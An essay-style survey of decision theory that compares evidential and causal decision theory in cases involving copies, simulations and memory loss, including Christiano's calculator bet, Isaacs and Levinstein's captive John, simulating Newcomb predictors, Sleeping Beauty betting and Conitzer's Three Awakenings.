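
- The agent is impartial, so she cares about the total that all her copies win or lose.
- The universe is so big that it contains many copies of her, all facing this choice.
- She treats uncertainty about mathematics as she treats uncertainty about anything else.
- She updates on what she sees, and then picks the act with the highest expected utility given her updated beliefs.

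Let there be N copies. If X is true, 0.99N of them see "true", and if they bet they win $0.99N between them. If X is false, only 0.01N see "true", and they lose $10N. Her choice is evidence that every copy who sees "true" chooses alike, so for her the values are:

- Bet: 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N ≈ 0.88N
- Refuse: 0

She takes the bet, and would risk up to $9,801 to win $1. Her credence favours X by 99 to 1, and so does the number of copies betting with her. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9,801 to 1, or a probability of about 99.99%. This double counts the share of copies who see "true", which enters once through her beliefs and again through the payoffs.

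It would cost the copies a lot of money. Suppose they consult their calculators about 200 such statements, half of them true, and bet at $1,000 to $1 whenever they see "true". They win $99N on the true statements and lose $1,000N on the false ones.

Christiano blames the updating for the double counting. An impartial evidentialist can't stop adding up payoffs over her copies without giving up either her impartiality or EDT, so he drops the updating instead. He thinks the usual arguments for updating are really arguments about how to bet, so an agent's updated "belief" is a result of the expected-utility calculation and should not be used as an input to it. If she leaves the probability of X at 50%, the copies' payoffs alone lead her to bet at 99 to 1, as she should. DiGiovanni objects that Christiano lets standards such as simplicity determine an agent's initial credences but has no principled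 reason to ignore such standards when deciding how she should revise those credences.

Another reply is that it is correct to count the copies, even after updating. One commenter imagines a case where every copy bets on whatever her own calculator shows. Then 99% of them win and 1% lose whether X is true or false, and nobody should accept these stakes. In Christiano's case, the copies who see "false" don't bet. If X is true, those are exactly the copies whose calculators are wrong, so everyone who bets wins. On this reply, the number of copies who bet along with the agent is a further effect of her decision, and EDT is right to include it.

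The commenter is right that the expected total is 0.88N if X is 99% likely. But the copies still lose $901N over the 200 statements, and the commenter doesn't explain why an impartial agent should be content with that. The argument does show that the result depends on which copies the agent takes her choice to be evidence about. Someone who agreed with the commenter about the structure of the case said that the agent should also consider the copies who see "false", since their reasoning mirrors hers. If she does, she will again bet at 99 to 1, even with her updated credence.

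A critic in the comments on DiGiovanni's defence compared combining updating with EDT to mixing purple paint. One painter adds red before the blue and another adds it after, and both get purple, but someone who follows both methods adds red twice and doesn't. DiGiovanni answers that updating and EDT do different jobs, since updating is about what to believe and EDT is about how to choose. That is a fair reply to the analogy, but his impartial agent still avoids heavy losses only if she gets the chance to commit herself before she looks at the calculator.

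### What an egoist counts

Without Christiano's first assumption, the double counting disappears. An egoist looking at the same calculator considers only what she herself will receive. If X is true, every copy she might be wins $1, and if it is false, every copy she might be loses $1,000. The bet is therefore worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −$9.01 to her, however many copies there are, and she won't accept odds beyond 99 to 1. The same goes for Sleeping Beauty if, at each awakening, she cares only about what she wins at that awakening. The waking bet is then worth 1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 6 ≈ −$2.33, so she refuses it and avoids the sure loss.

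An egoist can even lose money in expectation by *not* updating, as in a case from DiGiovanni. Ten people close their eyes and God tosses a fair coin. On heads he puts a red jacket on a random one of them, and on tails he puts one on everybody. He then offers each person in red a deal that, say, pays her $5 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. An egoist who doesn't update on her jacket keeps her credence in heads at 1/2, values the deal at 1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = $2, and accepts. But before the toss, she had only a 1 in 20 chance of getting heads and a red jacket, so planning to accept was worth 1/20 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = −$0.25. If she updates on the jacket, her credence in heads falls to 1/11, the deal is worth about −$0.45, and she declines.

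So double counting gives no reason to think that an egoist's sacrifices are a mistake. The averaging result still applies to her, as a variation on the calculator case shows. Suppose that half of the copies who see "true" are recipients, though none of them knows whether she is one. Each copy who sees "true" can pay $1, and if X is true, every payment by a non-recipient gives $5 to a recipient. When they all pay and X is true, recipients gain $4 and non-recipients lose $1, an average gain of $1.50. To an egoist who follows EDT, paying is therefore worth 0.99 × 1.50 − 0.01 × 1 ≈ $1.48. She pays, and if she is a non-recipient, she loses her dollar whether or not X is true. Yet she has counted herself only once, and her credence in X is the one everybody recommends.

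### Managing the news

Lewis charges that EDT recommends managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that EDT has this flaw but think he chose the wrong case to show it. They object that under EDT an act is rated higher for indicating that things outside the agent's control are as she wants them to be.

Defenders of this view argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it is irrational to favor an act because it is evidence of a good outcome. One reason is that people still disagree about the right choice. Another is that other theories recommend taking one box without counting such evidence in the act's favor. Under functional decision theory (FDT), for instance, an agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure produced a different output. The predictor's forecast depends on that procedure, so FDT treats the forecast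 as something she influences. An agent who takes one box therefore isn't necessarily doing so because it would be good news.

They offer a grimmer case. John's captors have secretly tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First they put him through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes green to indicate heads or red to indicate tails, and it is right 90% of the time. If John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red, and he is looking at a red light now.

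If he keeps his dollar, he should be 90% confident that they will torture him. If he pays, both flashes may be red, in which case only the opening flash is evidence and the chance of torture is 90%. Or the opening flash may have been green and this one red, in which case the two flashes cancel out and the chance is 50%. He can't rule out either case, so his credence in torture is between 50% and 90%, and he should pay according to EDT.

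The reason is easiest to see by counting red lights.

| John's choice when he sees red | Red lights per 100 runs with heads | Red lights per 100 runs with tails | Share of red lights that go with tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dollar | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| Pay | 29 | 189 | 86.7% |

Paying adds nine meaningless red lights to each column, which makes a red light weaker evidence of torture. John never pays more than $2 in all, so a drop of 3.3 percentage points in the probability of torture is worth the money if he would give more than about $61 to avoid torture.

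A halfer might object that when John sees a red light, he learns only that he sees red at least once. That happens in 59% of runs whether or not he pays, and his credence in torture would be about 84% either way. Isaacs and Levinstein block this objection by adding a coin flip that decides whether the light is bright in the first round and dim in the second, or the reverse. No two flashes then look alike, so John can condition on seeing, say, a dim red light. The major views about self-location agree that his credence in torture should then be 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. Readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality can replace John's other round with a twin who is sure to choose as he does.

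Appealing to introspection doesn't help either. Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that an agent can feel the beliefs and desires that move her before she acts, so she learns nothing further about the prediction from acting. But whether John's device is rigged depends on whether he actually pays, and no feeling beforehand makes that irrelevant. Nor does paying the dollar protect John from a bad decision later, since he has no later decision that depends on what he learns. EDT also recommends paying not to learn what is in Newcomb's opaque box, but an agent who pays for that keeps herself from taking both boxes once she knows.

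### If you're so smart

Evidentialists usually defend themselves by pointing to the one-boxers' millions. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replies that the predictor "pre-rewarded" irrationality.

Lewis hoped both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be, but to his regret, they can't. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million for whoever makes the choice that EDT rejects. His announcement makes that choice evidence that the agent will get the million, so EDT now recommends it, and the case is contradictory. An evidentialist can therefore never knowingly pass up the rewarded choice, as a two-boxer does, and she can go on treating the one-boxers' wealth as proof that one-boxing is rational. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff.

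She can't use that argument in John's case, because the captors torture those who pay exactly as often as those who don't. Paying only reduces the number of tortures *per red light*. Isaacs and Levinstein compare it to paying a company that predicts your migraines a day ahead an extra fee to send you false warnings as well, so that each warning is less alarming. Under EDT, you would have no reason to buy the false warnings, since your risk of a migraine stays the same. But when a warning arrives, it would be good news to learn that you had bought them, and John's payment now is evidence of the same kind.

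Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that such comparisons prove much either way, since for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average. He also describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

I think Isaacs and Levinstein are right about John. All his red lights belong to one man with one fate, so he has no reason to care how many there are.

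Copies can produce the same kind of mistake. One commenter on the calculator case imagines a woman who cares only about how much money a charity receives. She can give it $10, or spend the $10 on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. She can also cheaply create 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind she likes. If she is a thirder and follows EDT, she will buy the ticket and plan to make the copies only if she wins, all in her current state of mind. Her present experience would then occur 1,001 times if she wins and once if she loses, so her credence in winning is 10.01/11, or 91%, and the ticket appears to be worth $91 to the charity. Yet 100 women who followed this plan could expect to raise only $100 between them, when they could have given $1,000. A halfer would leave her credence in winning at 1% and donate the $10. The donation enters the sum only once,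 so the mistake isn't double counting. The ticket's apparent value comes entirely from evidence about location.

DiGiovanni grants that managing the news with copies is counterintuitive, but denies that it raises a new kind of problem for EDT. Evidentialists already face cases such as XOR Blackmail, in which a perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for money only if either a disaster has struck or you will pay, but not both. Once you have the letter, not paying means the disaster has struck, so EDT recommends paying. DiGiovanni accepts this, and notes that an evidentialist could have committed herself beforehand not to pay.

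In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) he explains why he isn't moved by a strong sense that an act is crazy. Judging that you should do something means claiming that you have good reasons for it, so the judgement can't itself be one of those reasons. It can only help you find them. Many people feel sure that they should cooperate with a twin, and also that it is wrong to choose an act merely for the good news it brings, but cooperating with a twin looks a lot like doing that. If nothing else justifies cooperating, and the independent case for EDT is strong enough, he thinks he may "end up embracing news management after all". He adds that one argument might make this easier to accept. If physics fixes both the past and the future, it isn't obvious why making a difference to the past should be stranger than making a difference to the future.

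This is a good answer to someone who says only that John *obviously* shouldn't pay, but not to Isaacs and Levinstein, who argue that he shouldn't because paying doesn't change the frequency of torture.

### Refusing to simulate

The woman in *Simulation argument meets decision theory* refuses to press "sim" because she wants to be the subject with $9, not because she wants to learn that she is the original, so the charge doesn't apply to her. She would press "not sim" even if nobody ever told her what she was. Isaacs and Levinstein themselves accept that EDT doesn't recommend taking a pill that makes you believe all is well. Likewise, it wouldn't recommend that she press "sim" and take a pill that convinced her she was the original, since she would still most likely be a copy with $2.

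Her results also differ from John's, because subjects who press "not sim" leave with more, on average, than subjects who press "sim". A causal decision theorist will object to counting by subject. If we count by experiment instead, the original does better with "sim". Refusing also doesn't save anyone from being a copy, because the copies would never exist. This objection looks like the same correction Isaacs and Levinstein made when they insisted on counting by person and not by red light.

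I think a copy's position is closer to the one-boxer's than to John's. John's red lights all go with a single outcome, so adding more of them changes nothing he cares about. Each copy, however, receives her own payoff. An egoist who may be any of the subjects can expect to receive the average payoff per subject, and the original's payoff matters to her only if she is the original. So we are back at Lewis's standoff between one-boxers and two-boxers.

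This only partly clears her of managing the news, which Gallow describes as favouring acts that bring good news about the world even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. "Not sim" fits that description, because if she is the original, as she will conclude she is, she has given up a dollar.

One participant in the forum discussion defended the woman by saying that her action determines the probability of which agent she has been all along. This sounds as if she could change the past and make herself the original. An evidentialist can make the more modest claim that a copy pressing "not sim" is an impossible outcome, which EDT ignores. The woman therefore leaves it out when she calculates the value of refusing, and she can do so without believing that she prevents it.

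## The view that correlated subjects share an interest

On one view, subjects who reason alike are one agent in several places, so an evidentialist who defends the woman at the button is wrong to treat her and her copies as separate people. If so, a sacrifice for a copy is no stranger than saving for old age, and the incentive to make it is genuine. The view draws heavily on an attempt to show that even a causal decision theorist should take one box in Newcomb's problem.

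### A predictor who simulates the chooser

In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. On this definition, a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

He then argues that Newcomb's predictor must be running such a simulation. A chooser can make her decision depend on any memory she likes. In his example, she counts the letters in the names of a summer camp, a counsellor and a forbidden candy bar she remembers, and takes one box because the total is odd. A predictor who didn't know about the candy bar would have missed this. He concludes that anyone who can reliably predict her choice of boxes can predict everything else about her, and must have a copy of her. She can't show that she is the original by pinching herself, because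 the copy does the same.

Readers objected that the predictor needs to model only the part of the brain that picks the boxes, and that people can't base a choice on any arbitrary part of their experience. The objections have some force, since most people with a million dollars at stake don't decide by counting letters. But they show only that some people's choices can be predicted without making a copy of them.

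Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, reached the same idea independently, and says that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on it twenty years earlier. He thinks philosophers had neglected to ask how the predictor predicts accurately. The only plausible method he sees is measuring the chooser's brain and simulating it. On a functionalist view, which identifies a mind by what it does, not what it is made of, the simulation is another conscious being, and the chooser can't rule out that she is that being. If she is, she chooses before the predictor acts, and her choice causes him to fill the box or leave it empty, without backward causation.

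Neal also answers the objection that a friend who can see into both boxes would advise taking both. If the predictor simulated only the chooser, the friend may not exist. If he does exist and understands the situation, he will advise her to take one box.

Suppose that she has a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. Under CDT, as *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* calculates, taking one box instead of two gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated and loses $1,000 if she is real:

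1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = 499,500

She doesn't need a credence anywhere near 1/2. One box comes out ahead whenever her credence in being simulated is above 1/1,001.

The same paper models a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. He tosses a coin, runs the simulation on tails, and on heads fills the box at random. This puts the chooser in a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, with one subject after heads and two after tails. A halfer has a credence of 1/4 in being simulated and a thirder 1/3. Both take one box, which raises the expected payoff by $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder.

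### Whose million is it?

A simulated chooser can't spend a real million, but the calculation treats it as a gain to her because it assumes she wants her real counterpart to be rich.

Neal makes the assumption openly, recommending one box "supposing" that the simulated chooser has sympathy for the real one or had always meant to give the money to charity. Aaronson left it out of his argument but told a commenter that the goal, by assumption, is to maximise the real chooser's earnings. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* leaves open whether the assumption is reasonable and says that it "may be a failure point".

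CDT, as before, sends an egoist back to both boxes if the predictor deletes her simulation as soon as it has chosen. At a credence of 1/2, one box is worse for her by

1/2 × 1,000 + 1/2 × 0 = 500

Under EDT, with a predictor who never errs, the values are:

- One box: 1/2 × 1,000,000 + 1/2 × 0 = 500,000
- Both boxes: 1/2 × 1,000 + 1/2 × 0 = 500

| What the chooser cares about | Advantage of one box under CDT | Advantage of one box under EDT |
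|---|---|---|
| The real chooser's money, whoever she is herself | $499,500 | $999,000 |
| Only the money she herself receives | −$500 | $499,500 |

Both calculations give taking one box an advantage of $499,500, but for different reasons. A causal decision theorist who cares about the real chooser takes one box because she may be simulated, in which case her choice can cause the box to be filled. An egoist who follows EDT does so because she may be real, in which case taking one box is evidence that it is full. The advantages are equal only if the chooser's credence that she is simulated is 1/2. At 90%, the causal advantage rises to $899,900 and the egoist's evidential advantage falls to $99,900.

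Without the assumption, Neal's answer to the friend fails too. A friend who cares only about the woman in front of him should tell her to take both boxes, since she gains $1,000 if she is real and loses nothing if she isn't.

An egoist who follows EDT doesn't need the shared interest in Newcomb's problem, but she does need it in counterfactual mugging, which *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* also discusses. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks a woman for $100. On heads, he simulates her being asked, and gives the real woman $1,000,000 if the simulation pays. So a woman who hears the request may be real (if the coin landed tails) or simulated (if it landed heads). If she cares about the real woman's money and gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, paying has an expected value of 1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $499,950, so CDT recommends it.

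For an egoist whose simulated self has nothing to gain or lose, paying is worth 1/2 × (−100) + 1/2 × 0 = −$50. EDT gives the same answer as CDT here. Only the real woman after heads would receive the million, and nobody asks her for anything, so a woman who hears the request knows that she is not the one who would receive it. The incentive to pay in this case comes entirely from the shared interest.

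### "Tethered together"

One of Aaronson's readers extended the argument, saying that if he might be the simulation, he would take one box there so that the real version of him could take both. Aaronson replied that the real version will also take one box, because the simulated chooser is "the same" person. He later described the real and simulated choosers as separate in space and time but "tethered together", with common interests.

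The correlation between the two subjects' choices rules out the case the reader had imagined, in which they choose differently, but it doesn't establish that they have common interests. An egoist can agree that her counterpart will do exactly what she does and still ask what she gains if the predictor is about to delete her.

The causal argument also fits awkwardly with the claim that the two are literally one person. In *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, the simulated chooser decides first, then the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and then the real chooser decides. Only the simulated chooser's decision affects the box, and afterwards she finds the boxes "full of static or something" and ceases to exist. A commenter who defended the argument said that CDT works here because we can treat the two as different people who make two decisions. On this view, not knowing which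 one you are is like knowing that you descend from somebody famous but not whether you are the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

That is a good defence of the causal reasoning, but it doesn't support the claim that the two share an interest. People don't usually want their relatives to have their money just because they have forgotten which relative they are. If the defender says instead that the two are one person, the interest is shared automatically, but it is harder to say what the credence of 1/2 is about.

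*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* offers another reason for the assumption: anyone designing an agent would want it to serve its real counterpart if it ever found itself simulated. That is true, but the fact that a designer would have made her differently doesn't give a simulated egoist who already exists a reason to care about somebody else.

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, makes a more limited claim. Predicting someone by simulating her works only if the simulated person can't tell she is simulated, so anyone facing such a predictor should be unsure whether she is the real person or the simulation. This uncertainty leads her to reason from "a more impartial stance", in which she doesn't yet know her position. An egoist can take that stance without changing what she wants. She considers the payoff of everyone she might be, as in the averaging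 result, and gives no weight to a payoff she is sure will go to someone else.

### Identifying with whatever acts as you do

Caspar Oesterheld has proposed that an agent should identify with every object in the world that is perfectly correlated with her. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, which he wrote with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer, suggests a justification. Perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If she believes that the prediction will match her act, she should then treat the prediction as an exact copy of herself, even if the predictor never simulated anyone. (The paper's theorems, which extend the simulation argument to many other problems, assume a single utility function for the agent wherever she may be, so they take the shared interest for granted.)

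A causal decision theorist has more use for this proposal than an evidentialist. *Naturalized induction* explains why with a case called One Button Per Agent. Two similar agents sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing agent 1's button creates 1 unit of utility, and pressing agent 2's destroys 50. You know that you are at least agent 1. If agent 2 is similar enough that you might also be her, you shouldn't press the button under either theory. If she isn't, you should press it under CDT, but not under EDT as long as your choices are strongly correlated. Under CDT, you can take agent 2's choice into account only if you believe you might be her.

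The case also stipulates that both agents have the same utility function. Suppose instead that they are egoists, and that agent 1 receives the 1 and bears the loss of 50, while agent 2 gains and loses nothing. If you think you are equally likely to be either, pressing is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5 under CDT, so you press. Under EDT it is worth 1/2 × (1 − 50) + 1/2 × 0 = −24.5, so you don't. A causal egoist who thinks she might be agent 2 no longer has a reason not to press, because as agent 2 she wouldn't care about agent 1's loss.

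It is also unclear what identifying with an object could mean. *Naturalized induction* considers treating a physical process as an implementation of a program to the extent that their outputs match, but finds this unsatisfactory because processes can have matching outputs without having similar experiences. Merge sort and insertion sort, for example, put a list in the same order by very different steps. One of Aaronson's readers gave a human example, though he was making a different point. If the simulation argument became famous, a predictor could check whether the chooser had heard of it and accepted it, instead of simulating the chooser.

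A chooser who faces that predictor knows that she isn't his checklist, because she is having experiences and the checklist isn't. She could still act *as if* she were choosing its result, which would lead her to take one box. But under EDT she would take one box anyway, since her choice is evidence of what the predictor wrote down. Identifying with the checklist would only add a belief about herself that she has good reason to think false.

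### Acting alike and wanting the same thing

The most direct reply to the shared-interest view is that two subjects can act alike and still have separate stakes, like the two copies in identical rooms who each wanted the $100. If a gunman is going to shoot one of two such women, each can want him to spare her and not the other, without being mistaken about her situation. Each woman might even accept that the copy is herself for every purpose in decision theory and still not want to die and have the copy take her place.

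Defenders of the view suspect that this preference rests on an illusion. If the universe destroyed everyone many times a second and rebuilt them exactly, nobody would notice, and it would be odd to find the news terrible. A person feels continuous because of her memories, and both women have the same memories. So before the copying, the original had no reason to favour either successor over the other.

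This is a serious argument about survival, but it applies to a woman who is about to be copied. If it succeeds, she can look forward to both futures. The women in the rooms have already been copied. When the gunman fires, only one of them will die, and the argument doesn't show that she gains anything from the other's survival.

Treating identical subjects as one person also has a drawback. Suppose that a runaway trolley is heading for five people whose brains are in exactly the same state, and that you could divert it towards one other person. If identical minds counted as a single person, you would have no reason based on numbers to save the five rather than the one. Most people who would divert the trolley for five ordinary strangers would presumably still do so, because they count five separate stakes even when the five people are exactly alike.

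Armstrong treats a shared interest as a preference that some agents have. His copy-altruistic Sleeping Beauty would rather eat a chocolate bar herself than let Cinderella have it, but she values her copies' welfare as much as her own. He doesn't think every Beauty must be like this. It isn't obvious to him that Beauty on Monday would give up one chocolate so that Beauty on Tuesday, who won't remember her, could have three.

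### Two kinds of selfishness

"Self-interest" needs a definition once an agent has copies. Armstrong points out that even a selfish agent has to value some future version of herself, since otherwise she would hardly be making decisions at all. He considers two criteria for which versions count: physical continuity and psychological continuity.

To compare them, he applies both to the coupon that pays £1 after tails, and labels the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. After heads only one of them exists, with an equal chance of each. If everyone who exists pays £x, the outcomes are worth, from Sleeping Beauty's point of view:

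| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish | Cares about all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x | 2 − 2x |

The two kinds of egoist differ only over the world where Snow White exists alone. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about that world because Snow White is then the only person with her mind. When both women exist, an egoist of either kind counts only her own gain. The shared interest appears only in the last column, and an agent has it only if she cares about her copies.

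Armstrong adds a comparison with a Sleeping Anti-Beauty, whose two copies after tails have opposed motives. The psychologically selfish Beauty values outcomes like someone who is evenly unsure whether she is the total utilitarian or the Anti-Beauty. After tails, the total utilitarian values the outcome at 2 − 2x and the Anti-Beauty values it at 0, because the two copies' gains cancel, so the average is 1 − x. An egoist is therefore halfway between wanting her copy to do well and wanting her to do badly, although all these agents can be equally sure that their copies will act as they do.

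Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem deletes the simulation before the real woman chooses. A psychologically selfish simulated woman could argue that her real counterpart will then be the only person with her mind, and so count the million as her own. CDT would then favor one-boxing by $499,500 again. A physically selfish woman couldn't argue this, so for her CDT would still favor two-boxing by $500. If the predictor let the simulation run on, both women would exist, and neither kind of egoist would count the other's money as her own. It would be odd for a simulated woman to have a selfish reason to enrich somebody else only when the predictor was going to delete her.

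Armstrong doubts that a theory of identity can settle what an agent should want. He thinks we should instead start with an agent's preferences and infer from them a useful concept of identity for her. If he is right, calling correlated subjects "one agent" means that they care about each other, and can't also be the reason they should.

### Shared, but added or averaged?

Even if the defenders are right that correlated subjects share an interest, this doesn't vindicate EDT's advice to an egoist in every case, because the subjects could share an interest in either their total or their average welfare.

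In the one-way transfer, it makes no difference whether the subjects care about their total or their average. Both subjects exist whatever they do, and paying raises their total by 8 and their average by 4. If they share this interest, even CDT recommends paying. A subject who cares about the total expects to cause a net gain of 9 if she is simulated and a loss of 1 if she is real, which gives an expected gain of 4 at equal credences. The simulated subject's payment then looks like a sensible transfer between subjects with a shared interest.

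In the button case, the choice between total and average matters because pressing "sim" raises the total and lowers the average. If the woman and her copies share an interest in their total, she should press "sim", and EDT's recommendation that an egoist press "not sim" is wrong. The recommendation is right if they share an interest in their average. The claim that they are all one agent doesn't imply either one, so a defender who wants every incentive to be genuine has to argue separately for the average.

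### The same reasoning with different goals

The simplest test of this view is a case in which two subjects' choices are correlated but their goals differ. In a hypothetical example, a woman facing Newcomb's boxes wants the money for a children's hospital. The predictor simulates a different woman, who reasons exactly as she does but wants money for an opera house and believes that her own boxes will pay for one. Because they reason the same way and each stands to gain equally by her own standards, they always make the same choice. The predictor fills the real opaque box if the simulated woman takes only one box.

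The real woman knows which of them she is, because she knows what she wants. Under CDT, she should take both boxes and collect the extra $1,000. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 to the hospital and taking both is worth $1,000, so she should take one.

Someone who identifies with everything that acts as she does has to decide whose goals to use when she imagines being the simulation. If she uses her own, CDT favors taking one box by $499,500 at a credence of 1/2 that she is the simulation, but only because she imagines that the simulation, an opera lover, wants to fund a hospital. If she uses the opera lover's goals, filling the real box is worth nothing to the simulation, and taking one box is worse by $500. Identifying with the simulation therefore leads her to take one box only if she assumes that they share a goal, which they don't in this case.

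A defender might reply that the chooser doesn't know whom the predictor simulates. She knows only that he is always right, and she may as well picture him as simulating her, since everything would look the same. That is reasonable if she has no information about his method. But if he shows her his method, a causal decision theorist who had relied on the shared interest should switch to two boxes, while an evidentialist has no reason to switch, because her choice is still as good a sign of the million.

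So evidence about conduct can give an evidentialist a reason to cooperate with a subject whose goals she doesn't share. In the one-way transfer, though, different goals would reveal to each subject which one she was. If the real subject wanted money for a hospital and the simulated one wanted it for an opera house, and both knew this, the simulated subject could tell from her own wishes that she was simulated, and she would keep her money.

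## The view that only causal effects should count

A causal decision theorist thinks the simulated subject should keep her money even if she has no idea which subject she is. Paying doesn't make her the real subject, and it doesn't make the other subject pay. It is only evidence that the other subject pays, and on this view evidence of a good outcome is no reason to act unless the act helps cause that outcome.

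The causalist can accept all the evidence, including that if the woman at the button presses "not sim", she will be right to conclude that she is the original. But if the woman is a copy, the original has already pressed "sim", and nothing the copy does will undo that. If she is the original, pressing "sim" creates a thousand copies without turning her into one of them. The causalist concludes that she should press "sim", which pays her a dollar more in either case.

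In both cases, CDT recommends the same act whatever the agent believes about who she is and what the others do. Her beliefs about who she is matter when they change which act has the better effects, which is why Dr. Evil surrenders under CDT too. A causalist with the same kind of doubt about who she is can justify some of the choices that evidentialists justify by correlation.

### What a thirder recovers

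A thirder who follows EDT loses $2 on Briggs's bets however the coin lands. If she follows CDT instead, she turns down the waking bet because accepting it today doesn't cause her to accept it on the other day, and so she avoids the loss.

Conitzer proves that this is no accident. He calls a Sleeping Beauty game additive if, for each way the coin can land, Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and the difference each choice makes to her total payout doesn't depend on her other choices. The total then has the form

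c(r) + Σ πᵢ(aᵢ)

where r is the result of the toss, c(r) is a fixed amount and πᵢ(aᵢ) is what her act at the i-th awakening contributes. In every additive game, a thirder who follows CDT maximises her expected total payout, as judged before the experiment. A halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't.

The proof depends on how thirders and halfers divide their credence among awakenings. Each awakening contributes to the expected total in proportion to the probability of the coin outcome that leads to it. A thirder's credence in each awakening is proportional to that probability, so the act that looks best to her on waking is also best for the total. A halfer splits the probability of each outcome among the awakenings that follow it. If tails leads to two awakenings, she gives each one half the weight it has in the expected total.

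In Conitzer's example, Beauty chooses Left or Right at each awakening in the standard experiment. Left pays 3 after heads, and Right pays 2 after tails.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer's causal value on waking | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 |
| Thirder's causal value on waking | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | 2/3 × 2 ≈ 1.33 |
| Expected total before the experiment | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2 |

The halfer chooses Left and gives up half a unit. Switching to EDT would fix this case, because she would then count choosing Right today as evidence of a second 2 after tails, but it doesn't work in general. Suppose a three-sided coin lands heads, tails or on its edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in a red room after heads, once in a blue room after tails, and once in each after edge. The colours stand for Conitzer's two kinds of information. Left yields 3 after heads or tails, and Right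 yields 2 at each awakening after edge.

In the red room, she thinks heads and edge are equally likely, so Left is worth 1.5. Her situation in the blue room mirrors this one, so choosing Right is strong evidence that she would also choose Right there. Under EDT, Right is therefore worth 1/2 × 4 = 2, and she chooses it in both rooms. Her expected total is then 4/3, whereas Left would have given her 2. A causalist ignores that evidence about the blue room, values Right at 1, and correctly chooses Left.

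### Three Awakenings

Conitzer doesn't think his theorem settles what Beauty should believe. One reason is that a halfer can deny that Beauty should still care, once she is awake, about her expected total as of Sunday. Conitzer also shows that CDT can do badly when a game isn't additive.

In Three Awakenings, there is no coin. Beauty wakes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, can't tell the days apart, and presses Left or Right each time. Her payout depends on how often she presses Right:

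| Presses of Right | Payout |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Beauty is sure that she makes the same choice on both of the other days. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right today raises her payout from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both, pressing Right today raises it from $0 to $100. Either way she gains $100, so under CDT she presses Right. She reasons the same way every day and leaves with $100, although she could have had $200 by always pressing Left, as EDT recommends.

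Her credences aren't the problem, because everyone agrees that each day has a probability of 1/3. Conitzer extends the example by adding a biased coin. With 99% probability she plays Three Awakenings, and otherwise she gets $100 for each press of Left. If she has the correct credence of 99% that she is playing Three Awakenings, she always presses Right and can expect $99. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would always press Left and could expect $201. So a causalist's earnings are a poor guide to whether her beliefs are right.

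### Policies that approve of themselves

Beauty could do better still if she were able to randomise. Conitzer's analysis leaves this out, but suppose that each day she independently presses Right with probability p. Her expected payout is

200(1 − p)³ + 900p(1 − p)² + 100p³

which is highest at p ≈ 0.146, where it is about $221. If she expects to follow that policy on the other days, the causal advantage of pressing Right today is

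100(1 − p)² − 600p(1 − p) + 100p²

At p ≈ 0.146 this is zero, so she has no reason to prefer either button and therefore none to depart from the policy.

Decision theorists call a policy ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to do anything else. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that if an agent may face the same choice several times without remembering it, and she is a thirder, every policy that is best ex ante (before she knows which situation is hers) is ratifiable under CDT. If she shifts her policy slightly towards one act, the expected payout changes by the causal effect of that act at each point where she might be, weighted by the number of times she can expect to be there. A thirder's probabilities for where she is are the same weights, rescaled to sum to 1. Under the best policy no shift improves the expected payout,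 so no act looks better to her than the ones she already plans.

Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in 2016 for agents who receive different observations but don't remember earlier ones. Her version covers Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, provided the predictor runs a copy of the agent to make its prediction. In her terms, the best policy is globally optimal, but CDT with thirder credences guarantees only local optimality.

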